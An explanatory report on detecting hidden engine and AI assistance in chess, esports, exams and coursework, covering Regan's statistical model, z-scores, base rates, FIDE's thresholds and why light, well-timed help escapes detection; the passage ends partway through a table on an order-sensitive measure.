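# Detecting hidden AI assistance in chess, esports, exams and coursework

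## Hidden AI help in competitions and how a detector is judged

Covert assistance is the hidden use of software that the rules of a contest, exam or course forbid. The software may be a chess engine (a program that plays far better than any human), a program that aims a weapon in a video game, or a language model that answers exam questions and writes essays. Chess federations, game publishers, universities and exam boards all try to detect it. Detection is statistically difficult for all of them because some honest people perform unusually well and some assisted people take care to look ordinary.

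Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster among the world's top 100 players, admitted hiding a phone in a toilet at the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024 and using it to open the chess site Lichess. The phone was found beside a handwritten request not to touch it. *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, the first ruling on the case by a disciplinary panel of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), records his admission.

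*Fortnite Tournament Cheater Faces USD 175,000 Legal Bill* (Kim, 2025) reports that Sebastian Araujo played the shooting game *Fortnite* with software that aimed for him and let him see through walls. After the publisher, Epic Games, banned him, he made new accounts, entered at least 18 more tournaments and won $6,850, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite cheater wins $6,850 in competitive tournaments, gets caught, now owes Epic*, which cites the court's ruling.

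Students can also hide AI use in remote exams. In October 2025, hundreds of students at Yonsei University in Seoul took an online mid-term for a course on natural language processing and ChatGPT. They had to keep their webcams pointed at their faces, hands and screens. Some changed the camera angle, switched between programs or copied the questions into AI tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea's assessment crisis* (2025).

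Hidden AI help is even simpler with an essay, since a student can give the question to a chatbot at home and hand in the reply. Ten European business school deans now regard written work as an unreliable sign of independent thinking, according to ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams*.

AI help became worth hiding once cheap software could outperform the person using it. In 1997 it took an IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Ordinary code on a phone can now beat anyone alive, says Kenneth Regan in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play*. Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, and FIDE relies on his statistical test. A strong player may need advice on only a move or two at a critical moment to win.

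Language models have brought the same imbalance to exams, including those taken in person. In November 2026 the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted photographing the questions with a miniature camera, sending them to an AI system and reading the answers on a phone. He had missed one of 160 questions in the first round (IANS, *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating*, 2026). Within weeks, Korean universities were using metal detectors and disposable coverings at their essay-based entrance exams (Jung, *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams*, 2026).

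### What investigators can examine

Evidence of hidden assistance comes from the work itself, from how the participant behaves while producing it, and from physical or digital traces of the help.

The work is the record of moves, answers or text. In chess, an analyst runs each position through an engine and computes two figures. The match rate is the share of the player's moves that equal the engine's first choice. The centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. For essays, an AI-text detector estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote the text. A model's maker can also build in a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the output recognisable later. Analysing the work needs no camera or search, and an analyst can do it years afterwards, but the result is always a matter of degree. Regan tells chess arbiters in *Prof. Regan's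 statistical system explained* that games contain nothing like the "chemical antibodies" that a drug test might pick up.

Behavioural evidence concerns how a participant produced the work. It includes the time spent on each move, mouse movements, typing rhythm and absences from the board. Game and exam programs send much of this to their operators as telemetry, a record of inputs and events. Proctoring, which is supervision in person, by camera or by software on the participant's computer, adds what a supervisor can see. Most behavioural signs have innocent explanations, such as leaving the board to use the toilet, and a participant who knows where the camera points can act outside its view.

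A trace is a hidden phone, a cheating program on a disk or a connection to an outside machine. In 2018 the Esports Integrity Coalition banned the *Counter-Strike* professional Nikhil Kumawat for five years (ESIC, 2018). His drive from one tournament held the same cheating program that had got his team disqualified from another, and an analysis of his matches showed the program in use. Traces come closest to direct proof, but investigators have to get hold of the device, and a phone lying beside a laptop leaves nothing on the laptop. Some cheats move the program off the game computer. Araujo was originally banned after using a direct memory access device, which is hardware that reads a computer's memory from outside. In February 2026 Epic Games began to require three security features on every PC in a *Fortnite* tournament, one of which controls that kind of access (*New Fortnite Anti-Cheat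 PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action*). Epic also uses machine learning to look for suspicious behaviour and takes reports from players.

Investigators usually combine different kinds of evidence. In Shevchenko's case, the arbiters had the phone, and two opponents had complained that he kept getting up to use the toilet. After the chief arbiter had the toilet locked, Shevchenko tried the door but did not use another toilet that was open. The evidence from his moves was inconclusive.

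### How surprising a result is

Analysts express the evidence from the work as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a result differs from what honest play predicts:

z = (observed result − expected result) ÷ standard deviation

Regan explains the z-score scale with coin flips. A hundred flips of a fair coin should give 50 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 60 heads is z = 2. In chess, playing the engine's preferred move counts as heads. The expected number of matches depends on the player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used to calculate the expected score between two players. Someone rated near 2100 should match the engine on about 50 moves in 100. If chess moves behaved exactly like coin flips, 60 matches would again be z = 2. But some positions have an obvious best move and others do not, and Regan's model of human play adjusts for that.

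According to the lecture slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, an honest result on the bell curve reaches z = 2 about once in 44 tries, z = 3 once in 741, z = 4 once in 31,574 and z = 5 once in about 3.5 million. These odds apply to one player chosen in advance, not to the most extreme player in a large group. Regan counts close to 100,000 player results a year in FIDE prize events, so about three honest players a year should pass z = 4 by luck. Statisticians call this the look-elsewhere effect. When enough people are tested, some extreme results will appear by chance.

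Regan uses golf to explain why other evidence matters. If more than 10,000 golfers tee off at short holes over a weekend, somebody will hit a hole in one. But if ten golfers out of 5,000 have a black mark in their jackets, a hole in one by one of those ten would be a real coincidence. A phone found in a toilet marks a player in the same way. Regan therefore treats z = 2.5 as strong support when other evidence exists, and would consider a judgement on statistics alone only at about z = 5.

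### False alarms and the base rate

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest people or works it flags, and its detection rate is the share of assisted ones it flags. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag lowers both rates, so an organiser who wants fewer false accusations has to let more cheats through. How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of the tested group that had covert assistance.

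Regan's standard example is a medical test that is 99.9% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, the one sick person will almost certainly test positive, but so will about ten (0.1%) of the 9,999 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a one in eleven chance of being ill.

If the disease instead affects one person in 100, then 100 of the 10,000 people are ill, and nearly all of them test positive on the same test. The 9,900 healthy people still produce about ten false alarms, so there are now about ten true positives for each false alarm.

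The two diseases stand for over-the-board chess, which is played in person, and online chess. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000, or perhaps one in 5,000, cheats over the board, and that between 1% and 2% cheat online. He then makes the test thirty times more accurate, which corresponds to about z = 4. The table applies both versions of the test to both base rates.

| False-positive rate | Base rate | Cheats flagged per 10,000 tested | Honest people flagged | Cheats per false alarm |
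|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 300 |

A z-score of 4 online gives odds of 300 to 1 that the player cheated. The same score in an in-person tournament gives about 3 to 1, so roughly one flagged player in four would be innocent. Acting on odds like that can do great harm to the accuser as well as the accused. In July 2026, FIDE suspended the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for at least a year; he had accused the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky of cheating, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

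The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged people who cheated = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

Regan's example sets d at nearly 1, which is optimistic. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how far apart the two error rates can be. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) ran a detector on simulated matches of up to 60 games. It flagged none of 400 honest matches and 98% of those with blatant help, but fewer than 1% of those with subtle help. They warn that the absence of a flag is therefore no evidence of innocence. A low detection rate also makes a flag less reliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people cheat, and a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches only one cheat in ten. It will flag ten cheats and about ten honest people, so a flagged person is about as likely to be honest as to have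 cheated.

The base rate is the least certain number in the formula. The slides *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* give the extreme case, in which nobody cheats and every flag is false. Regan's rate of one in 10,000 is a common estimate among chess people that fits his own data, but nobody has an actual count of cheats.

### Why competitions are a useful place to study detection

It is usually clearer what counts as covert AI assistance in contests than in other settings, because contests have explicit rules. FIDE forbids a player to consult a phone during a game, and Yonsei had forbidden AI in its mid-term. Coursework often lacks such rules, and without them there is no way to judge whether a detector has correctly identified a violation. Times Higher Education reported that 77% of the 131 South Korean universities examined by the country's council for university education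 had no formal policy on AI.

Chess records are also unusually complete. A chess score lists every move by both sides, and anyone can analyse it again with a better method. According to *Ken Regan '81* (Wenner, 2016), Regan's software covered more than 31,000 performances in almost 150,000 games in 2015 alone. A performance is one player's moves through a whole tournament.

Another advantage of chess and Go is that an engine can rank the legal moves in any position, so the quality of a move does not depend on the opinion of the accuser or the accused. Players' ratings also show how well they normally play. An essay, by contrast, has no best next sentence to compare with the one the student wrote.

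### The missing ground truth

The field's great weakness is that we seldom learn whether an accused person cheated. Kumawat's case is one of the clear ones. PC Gamer's *CS:GO pro who cheated gets five-year ban* (2018) reported that the program was on his drive and that he apologised in public.

Shevchenko's case is more typical of the problem. He admitted opening Lichess on the phone but denied using an engine, and it is still unknown whether an engine chose any of his moves. In Regan's analysis, one engine gave a z-score above 2.5 and the newer engines all gave scores below it. The panel found him guilty of attempted cheating. It could not conclude to its "comfortable satisfaction" (the standard of proof in sports discipline, between the balance of probabilities and beyond reasonable doubt) that he had completed the act, but it added that the statistics did not exonerate him. In the appeal,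 FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), the federation's Fair Play Commission argued that the rules treat attempted and completed cheating alike because people caught with a device deny having used it, and the use is hard to prove. FIDE announced that the appeal panel had confirmed his guilt and the three-year ban, with one year suspended, and had revoked his grandmaster title.

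Even less is known about people whom nobody accuses. Yonsei University said that 40 students had admitted cheating (*A.I. Cheating Rattles Top Universities in South Korea*, The New York Times, 2025). In a poll on a student message board, 211 of 387 respondents said they had cheated. The poll is weak evidence, since respondents chose whether to take part and some may have cheated with textbooks rather than AI, but its total is about five times the university's. The chess grandmaster Fabiano Caruana has said that he knows of a cheat whom Regan's test missed, and Regan conceded to Time that the test is "not so sensitive". The Korean tax accountant came forward only after readers of a media interview found his scores suspicious, and he then admitted cheating in an accountancy exam too.

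Nobody can calculate a working system's detection rate from its records, because that would take a list of all the cheats, including those who got away. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of those players were honest or how many cheats kept their accounts.

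Researchers get around the problem in different ways, each with limitations. Mathematical work and simulation can show how well a detector would perform if people played as the model assumes. In experiments, researchers decide who receives help or which texts a machine writes, so they can measure both error rates, but volunteers with nothing at stake may not cheat the way a professional would. Platform and publisher records cover very many real cheats but include only people their systems flagged. Surveys can count cheats who were never caught, if they answer honestly. Case files show how investigators weighed moves, behaviour and devices together, and occasionally contain a confession, but they cover only cases strong enough to bring.

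## How chess moves are tested for engine help

The statistical test that FIDE uses today grew out of an accusation against Kramnik himself, made during his world championship match with Veselin Topalov in Elista, Russia, in October 2006. Fifteen minutes before the seventh game, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, released what he called "coincidence statistics", which compared Kramnik's moves with the first choices of a commercial engine, Fritz 9 (ChessBase, *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9*, 2006). Danailov left out the opening moves, which players know by heart. In the figures ChessBase printed, Kramnik matched the engine on 41 of 65 moves in the first game and 40 of 46 (87%) in the second.

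Regan had resisted requests to work on computer chess until then, according to his slides for a talk, *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026). He ran the games through Fritz 9 himself and published the results as *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*. For the second game he got nearly the same match rate as Danailov, 85%. But 25 of Kramnik's 46 moves were basically forced, so a strong player would have found them without help.

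If Kramnik matched the engine on all 25 forced moves, he also matched it on about 14 of the other 21. Regan has since estimated that the best players match an engine on slightly more than half of the positions that have no obvious best move. At that rate, a top player would match it on 10 or 11 of the 21 moves, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so 14 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Regan called the match rate on those moves "highly random".

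Danailov had published no logs or engine settings, and the settings matter because an engine's chosen move can change as it searches deeper. Regan recorded the engine's choice at four depths, from 11 to 14 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). When he gave the deeper searches more weight, the match rate for the second game fell to 75%. For some of the other games he used the 13-half-move search, which took one to three minutes on his laptop. *Methodology for Elista WC 2006 Testing* says he chose this depth because Topalov's team had described Kramnik going to the bathroom for only a minute or two at a time. In the third game Topalov matched Fritz more often than Kramnik did.

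Regan's preliminary conclusion was that the statistics did not establish cheating, though he added that they did not rule it out. ChessBase (2022) later wrote that he had "debunked" the accusation, a stronger claim than he made at the time.

### Why a fixed limit on matches fails

In a 2013 talk, *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan argued against punishing anyone who matches the engine on a fixed share of moves, such as 70%. In his data, players rated 2800 matched the engine on 57.8% of moves, players rated 2400 on 51.8% and players rated 2000 on 45.8%. A 60% match rate would therefore be ordinary for a world champion but far above expectation for a club expert.

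The limit also has to account for the positions a player reaches, not just the player's rating. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. Regan's model of human play projects 56.8% for Tal's positions and 51.0% for Karpov's, so Karpov matched about as often as the model projects. At the Aeroflot tournament in 2012, the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched on 69.1% of his moves but scored only 3½ points out of 9. The model's baseline for a 2700-rated player in those games was already 61.7%.

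### How the model predicts a move

*Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that calculates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each legal move. An engine first gives every legal move a value in pawns, where +1.50 means that the player to move is in effect a pawn and a half ahead. The model uses no chess information except these values and how they change as the engine searches deeper, so it doesn't even include what the pieces are.

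For each move i, the model takes the gap δᵢ between its value and the value of the best move. It then assigns the move a probability:

pᵢ = p₁^exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability of the engine's first choice, and exp is the exponential function. The best move has a gap of zero, so its exponent is exp(0) = 1 and the formula gives p₁. A worse move has a larger exponent and, because p₁ is less than 1, a smaller probability. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p₁. It is close to 1 if every alternative loses a piece, and much lower if five moves are almost equally good.

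The two remaining numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better because dividing by a small s magnifies a small gap. Consistency, c, measures how well the player avoids large mistakes. A high c is better because it lowers the probability of moves with large gaps. Regan associates the first skill with Karpov, a strategic player, and the second with Tal, a tactical one.

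His fitted values for Montreal 1979 are s = 0.0156 and c = 0.307 for Karpov, and s = 0.0262 and c = 0.365 for Tal. The table applies the formula to an invented position with three legal moves and leaves out the model's later refinements.

| Move | Gap from the best move | Probability for Karpov | Probability for Tal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| Second | 0.10 pawns | 21.9% | 23.9% |
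| Third | 0.50 pawns | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Karpov is slightly more likely to find the best move, but he is also nearly twice as likely to make the half-pawn mistake.

Economists' models of choice usually make each option's probability a multiple of p₁, the probability of the best option, instead of a power of it. Regan found that using multiples greatly underestimates how often people play the second- or third-best move, while using powers underestimates it only slightly.

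To connect s and c with ratings, Regan's software takes many games by players of similar strength and looks for the values of s and c at which the projected number of engine matches and the projected centipawn loss both equal the players' actual figures. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes the training data as all available in-person games at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019 between players close to the same rating level. The levels run from 1025 to 2825 in steps of 25.

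Regan later added a correction for tempting moves, which look good in a shallow search but turn out badly in a deeper one. People tend to fall for these moves. With the correction, the model predicts an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions. The share of moves it predicts correctly rises by two or three percentage points.

### From probabilities to a z-score

For a cheating test, Regan takes s and c from the player's rating, not from the games under suspicion. The model then gives the probability p₁ of an engine match in each position of those games. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. If the positions were independent, the variance would be the sum of p₁ × (1 − p₁), and the standard deviation would be its square root.

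This calculation automatically accounts for forced moves. A recapture that the model expects 98% of the time adds 0.98 to the expected matches but only about 0.02 to the variance, so a player gets almost no credit for finding it.

However, moves in the same game are not quite independent, so the simple sum makes the standard deviation too small. Regan increases it, which lowers z-scores by 10–15%, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*.

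Suppose, in an invented case, that a player's games contain 300 positions and the model expects 156 matches, with a corrected standard deviation of 7.75. The player makes 187 matches:

z = (187 − 156) ÷ 7.75 = 4.0

An honest player would score z = 4 or higher about once in 31,600 tries. The table applies Bayes' theorem to this score, using cheating rates of one in 10,000 in person and one in 50 online. It shows results for two cases, one in which every cheat reaches z = 4 and one in which only one in ten does.

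| Setting | Detection rate | Odds that the player cheated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 100% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| In person | 10% | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |
| Online | 100% | 640 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Online | 10% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Regan argues that the detection rate does not affect these odds, because a test that flags only a tenth of the cheats would generally also flag only a tenth of the brilliant honest performances. But he calibrates the test so that honest players pass z = 4 at the rate the bell curve predicts, one in 31,600. That rate stays the same however many cheats the test misses, so the odds fall as it misses more of them, as the table shows.

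Matching is one of three tests whose results the software combines into one z-score. The second test counts a match when the player chooses any move that ties for best, since 8–10% of positions have more than one best move. The third compares the player's centipawn loss with the projected loss, after scaling.

### The Intrinsic Performance Rating

The same model can estimate how well someone played. Regan fits s and c to the player's own moves, instead of taking them from a rating, and converts the result into an Elo figure he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. This rating depends on the quality of the moves, not on who won.

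An Intrinsic Performance Rating estimated from a single tournament is imprecise. At Montreal, Karpov was officially rated 2705 and Tal 2615, but their Intrinsic Performance Ratings were 2625 ± 155 and 2730 ± 185. Those margins are too wide to tell which of them played better. For all the players together, the estimate was 2575 ± 50, against an average official rating of 2621.

Regan finds the measure more useful for large groups. He uses it to study how fast young players improve and whether a given rating means the same strength in different countries or decades.

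### Screening and the full test

Running the full model takes hours of computing per game, which is too long to test every player in a large tournament. FIDE therefore recognises two stages of testing, as Regan explains to arbiters.

In the first stage, screening, software counts the player's moves that match the engine's choice and measures the centipawn loss, normally from move 9 to move 60. It converts the result into a Raw Outlier Index, on which 50 is the expected value for a player of that rating and the standard deviation is 5. An index of 65 is three standard deviations above expectation. With a fast server, results for every player can be ready within an hour of the games finishing.

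Arbiters can use Regan's index to decide whom to watch. He labels 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. A single high index doesn't prove cheating, because a very large event should contain one or two honest players with an index of 65 or higher. In 2023 his screening produced a 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who scored only 4 points out of 9.

Screening also helps arbiters assess complaints. Someone who checks a suspect's games at home may count a match whenever the engine shows the suspect's move at any point in its search, or pick out only the most suspicious stretch of play. The screening software runs the engine the same way for everyone and uses whole games. If the index is below 60, an arbiter may dismiss the complaint unless there is more specific evidence. The reports also cover the opponents' moves, and a surprising run of wins sometimes turns out to be due to opponents playing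 unusually badly.

Screening compares a player with the average for that rating, without accounting for how difficult the positions were. The full test accounts for difficulty by using the move-by-move probabilities. Most often, the positions turn out to have been more clear-cut than usual, which raises the expected number of matches and lowers the z-score, often into the normal range even when the index was above 65. Only the full test is suitable for a judgment. Regan has resisted making it available on demand at tournaments to prevent a rush to judgment.

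### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, set three thresholds:

| Use of the z-score | Threshold | How often honest play reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 |
| Online chess, no other evidence | 4.25 | almost 1 in 100,000 |
| In-person chess, no other evidence | 5.00 | almost 1 in 3.5 million |

A score above the online or in-person threshold creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE then opens disciplinary proceedings, the player must prove their innocence. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved, but the same thresholds would apply to any other method it approves. A complaint based only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating counts as manifestly unfounded.

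FIDE updated its fair-play definitions, financial rules and title rules in December 2025 (FIDE, 2025), but its listed decisions up to September 2026 include no change to the thresholds (FIDE, 2026). The current rule does not use the threshold of 4.5 given in some accounts, including *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera.

FIDE aims to meet the "comfortable satisfaction" standard of proof, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses but has not quantified. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence, or odds of roughly 100 to 1 up to 1,000 to 1, and prefers 99.5%. FIDE puts the odds that a player at the online threshold cheated at about 1,000 to 1, which corresponds to a cheating rate of about 1% if nearly every cheat reaches the threshold. On the same assumption, z = 5 in person gives odds of about 350 to 1 if one player in 10,000 cheats. If only one cheat in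 ten reached z = 5, the odds would be 35 to 1, or 97%, which is below Regan's range.

The threshold of 2.50 rests on the same reasoning as Regan's golf example. In a chess case he describes, a player with z = 3.29 wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather. Honest play reaches that score about once in 2,000 results. If ten players a year dress like that, an honest one will also reach that score about once in 200 years. But if officials kept a list of ten equally rare oddities, they would wrongly suspect somebody about once in 20 years. Regan also warns against counting oddities unrelated to cheating, such as green sneakers. In the sweater case, a sharper version of the model and more games later raised the player's overall score above 6.

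### Searching many players and many games

Even z = 5 is subject to the look-elsewhere effect. With about 100,000 player results a year, some honest player should reach it by chance about once in 35 years. Regan considers a one-in-35 chance of error too high for a verdict if one looks only at that year's largest score. But real cheating is found more often than once in 35 years, so he proposes dividing the 3.5-million-to-1 odds against such a score arising by chance by 25,000 to 50,000 instead of 100,000, which leaves odds between 70 to 1 and 140 to 1.

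This correction overlaps with the one for the base rate. Suppose that 100,000 results include ten from cheats, all of which reach z = 4. About three results from honest players will also reach it by chance, so the ratio of cheats to honest players is about 3 to 1, as in the first row of the odds table. Applying both corrections in full would count the honest players twice.

The tolerable error rate also depends on the number of cases. Regan points out that if ten cases a year reach judgment, 99.5% confidence means one wrong verdict in 20 years. Online chess has more than 10,000 cases a year, so the same confidence would mean at least 50 wrong verdicts a year.

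Searching within one player's games creates a similar problem. A nine-round tournament contains 45 runs of one or more consecutive games, so an accuser who picks out rounds 5 to 8 because they seem suspicious has in effect tried all 45. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of attempts. With 45 attempts, a probability of one in 31,600 becomes about one in 700.

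Selecting moves by thinking time can mislead even more. Regan looked at the two 2024 Candidates tournaments, which choose the challengers for the world titles. The players' average rating was 2627. On moves they made within five seconds, they played at a level well over 3000, higher than any human's rating. On moves that took at least ten minutes, they played at only about 2200. People move quickly when the right move is obvious, so a collection of fast moves will make honest players look like engines.

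Several high scores in one tournament can be good evidence that somebody cheated, but they don't show who. Regan gives a hypothetical example of three players in a 500-player tournament who each score z = 3.54, which honest play reaches about once in 5,000 results. In a field of 500 honest players, three or more would reach that score by chance in about one tournament in 6,500. With 100,000 results a year, the equivalent of 200 such tournaments, this would happen about once in 30 years. Regan therefore overstates the evidence when he combines the three scores as (3 × 3.54) ÷ √3 = 6.13 and calls the confidence that somebody cheated astronomical, even after a look-elsewhere correction.

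### How far Regan has validated the model

Regan first checks whether the test is safe, meaning that honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve. He runs millions of random trials on what he calls "Frankenstein players", artificial players whose moves come from real games. The trials mostly use sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, and he adjusts the standard deviations until high scores are no more common than they would be under the bell curve. He also compares the model's projections with quantities it was not fitted to, such as the number of one-pawn mistakes, and finds they agree tolerably well.

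It is much less certain whether the test catches cheats. Regan answers the question of safety with a plain yes, but his slides have "Can improve?" beside sensitivity. He has accepted a less sensitive model to get one that is robust and that he can explain. The model also doesn't use thinking times, which are missing from many game records.

Oxera reports that Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) analysed 120,000 games played before 2005, when help from an engine would have been nearly impossible, and that at least 92 players would still have been flagged as suspicious. This casts doubt on the safety of the method, but how much it undermines FIDE's test depends on the threshold for "suspicious". A threshold near z = 3 would produce many false alarms in so large a collection, but 92 honest players above z = 5 would mean that the model was badly wrong.

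### When the rating is out of date

Every z-score also depends on a roughly accurate player rating. The model predicts weaker moves for a player with a low rating, so someone who has improved since the last rating update will seem to play too well. This problem affects young players most, and the pandemic made it worse by freezing official ratings while those players kept improving.

In Regan's 2013 figures, the match rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points. Suppose the player in the worked example is a teenager whose true strength is 300 points above the official rating. The expected number of matches rises from 156 to about 169.5, and the z-score falls from 4.0 to about 2.3. Honest players score 2.3 or higher about once in 90 tests.

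Regan therefore estimates young players' true strength himself. In autumn 2020 he fitted a simple formula to youth tournaments held five to seven months after the ratings froze. It adds about 15 points a month for most teenagers, 20 for players aged 12 and 13, and 25 for younger children, with smaller increases for those rated above 2000. He was still using nearly the same formula in May 2024, and it often applied to more than half the entrants in large open tournaments. He describes this as running a more accurate rating system "from the back of an envelope".

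Regan says the formula has held up well, but it is an average, and some children improve much faster. He says the dispute over the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, whose rating rose quickly from 2465 to 2700, exposed a lack of rigorous studies of how young players develop.

A rating that is too low inflates the z-score more as games are added, because the extra matches it causes grow in proportion to the number of positions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A rating 100 points too low adds about 0.6 to the z-score over 300 positions and about 3.2 over 9,000 positions, or roughly 300 games. Regan warns about this for players who play hundreds of games in weekly online tournaments.

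Faster chess needs a further adjustment because people play worse with less time. When tournaments moved online during the pandemic, Regan had reliable data for only a few time limits, mostly from elite events. He fitted a curve to this data to estimate how much strength players lose at other speeds. A z-score from fast online games therefore depends on that curve as well as the player's rating.

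### Measures for Go

Go engines can also be used to check each move, with the effect measured in points. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) defines the effect of a move as the engine's estimate of the final score after the move minus its estimate before. It uses points rather than winning chances because a one-point mistake may change the winning chance by 5% early in a game and by 50% near the end. In one online game, White's moves were almost perfect until White's winning chance reached 98%. After that, White gave up points without endangering the win, as many Go engines do when they are far ahead. Other warning signs are a nearly constant delay before each move and repeated moves that a human would find unnatural. But the average effect depends on the type of game, so it can't be converted directly into a rating. The method has no equivalent of Regan's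 expected score for a player of known strength, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had no hard evidence that the suspected players had cheated.

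## Mathematical limits on detecting light assistance

Regan's test adds up small amounts of evidence over hundreds of moves, so it works best against players who get help on most of them. In a letter that ChessBase printed with McClain's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* (2012), Regan wrote that cheating on essentially every move shows up, but "one-move helps won't show up".

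At the top level, help with one move can be enough to change a game's result. At Las Palmas in 1996, Garry Kasparov agonised over his 20th move against Viswanathan Anand because he couldn't make a tempting pawn push work. The game ended in a draw, and his helpers told him immediately afterwards that the push would have won. When Regan ran the game through the engine Rybka 3, it found the push several moves ahead.

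### What one or two moves are worth

Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured the value of such help in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*. He had the engine Stockfish play both sides at an Elo rating of 1500, the level of a player past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. A win counted as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Keren averaged each result over a million games, which kept the standard error below 0.001.

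| Moves replaced per game (at most) | White's score, moments chosen at random | White's score, moments chosen well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested |

One well-chosen engine move helps far more than five random ones, and a single random one has no measurable effect. When a simpler method was used to choose when to replace White's moves, White scored 0.838 with up to three replacements and 0.907 with up to four.

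The Elo system converts an average score S into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(S ÷ (1 − S)). A score of 0.705 corresponds to about 150 points and 0.822 to about 265. Moving first accounts for about 10 points of each difference.

These figures probably overstate what a person would gain. Keren compared his engine games with Lichess games between people rated 1500 to 1520. When White had an advantage at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine scored 0.81 and people scored 0.64. Across the positions he compared, people scored about 0.08 less than the engine. He therefore puts the human score with one assisted move at about 0.63, which is still equivalent to about 90 rating points. Even that may be too high, because the gap between engine and human scores is widest for large advantages, which are the kind that well-timed help produces.

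The engine's mistakes are also unlike a person's. Stockfish weakens itself by adding random bias when it chooses among candidate moves, whereas people miscalculate or run short of time. A person who receives one brilliant move may not understand how to follow it up. Keren also tested only one playing strength. Grandmasters make fewer mistakes for an engine to correct, but they are better at winning from a small advantage, so a hint could be more or less valuable at their level.

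### Why the z-score barely moves

In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 7.75 engine matches over 300 positions. If those positions come from a nine-game tournament, one assisted move per game adds at most nine matches, and fewer if the player would have found some of those moves alone. The average z-score rises from 0 to at most 9 ÷ 7.75, or about 1.2. If the scores still follow a bell curve, a cheat who gains all nine matches will reach FIDE's threshold of 2.5 in about one tournament in 11, and the threshold of 5 in about one in 16,000.

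Centipawn loss may change more, since well-timed help prevents large mistakes. But honest players also make few large mistakes in some tournaments.

Regan addressed this criticism in *Littlewood's Law* (2013). He wrote that if a player cheats on a few critical moves and the score is not statistically significant, statistical analysis cannot establish the cheating. Scores somewhat above 2 are harder to judge, because light cheating and an honest player's good week look the same.

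### When the same moves fall on different positions

A total also doesn't show which positions the player matched. Suppose a model gives Anna and Ben the same 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% chances of matching the engine in four positions. Anna matches it in the two easy positions and Ben in the two hard ones. Both have two matches against an expected 2.2, a z-score of −0.25. Yet under the model, Anna's pattern has a probability of about 40% and Ben's only 0.12%.

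Turk and Polson prove more generally that redistributing the same good and bad moves among a fixed set of positions does not change the match rate, the average centipawn loss or Regan's z-score. In principle, a cheat could therefore use an engine in hard positions and play badly enough elsewhere to keep all three measures normal.

No real game can be an exact rearrangement of another, because a different move leads to different positions. In the example, the probabilities from Regan's model separate Ben from Anna. That information is lost only when the matches are added up, so the proof does not show that the model itself lacks it.

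Turk and Polson propose a measure that depends on order, called the Lévy area:

A = ½ × Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the difficulty of the position at move t, qₜ is the quality of the move played there, and Σ is the sum over the game. The measure is positive if good moves tend to come just after hard positions and negative if they tend to come just before. The table applies it to three moves with difficulties 0, 1 and 0.

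| Quality of the three moves | Where the good move falls | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Just after the hard position | +½ |
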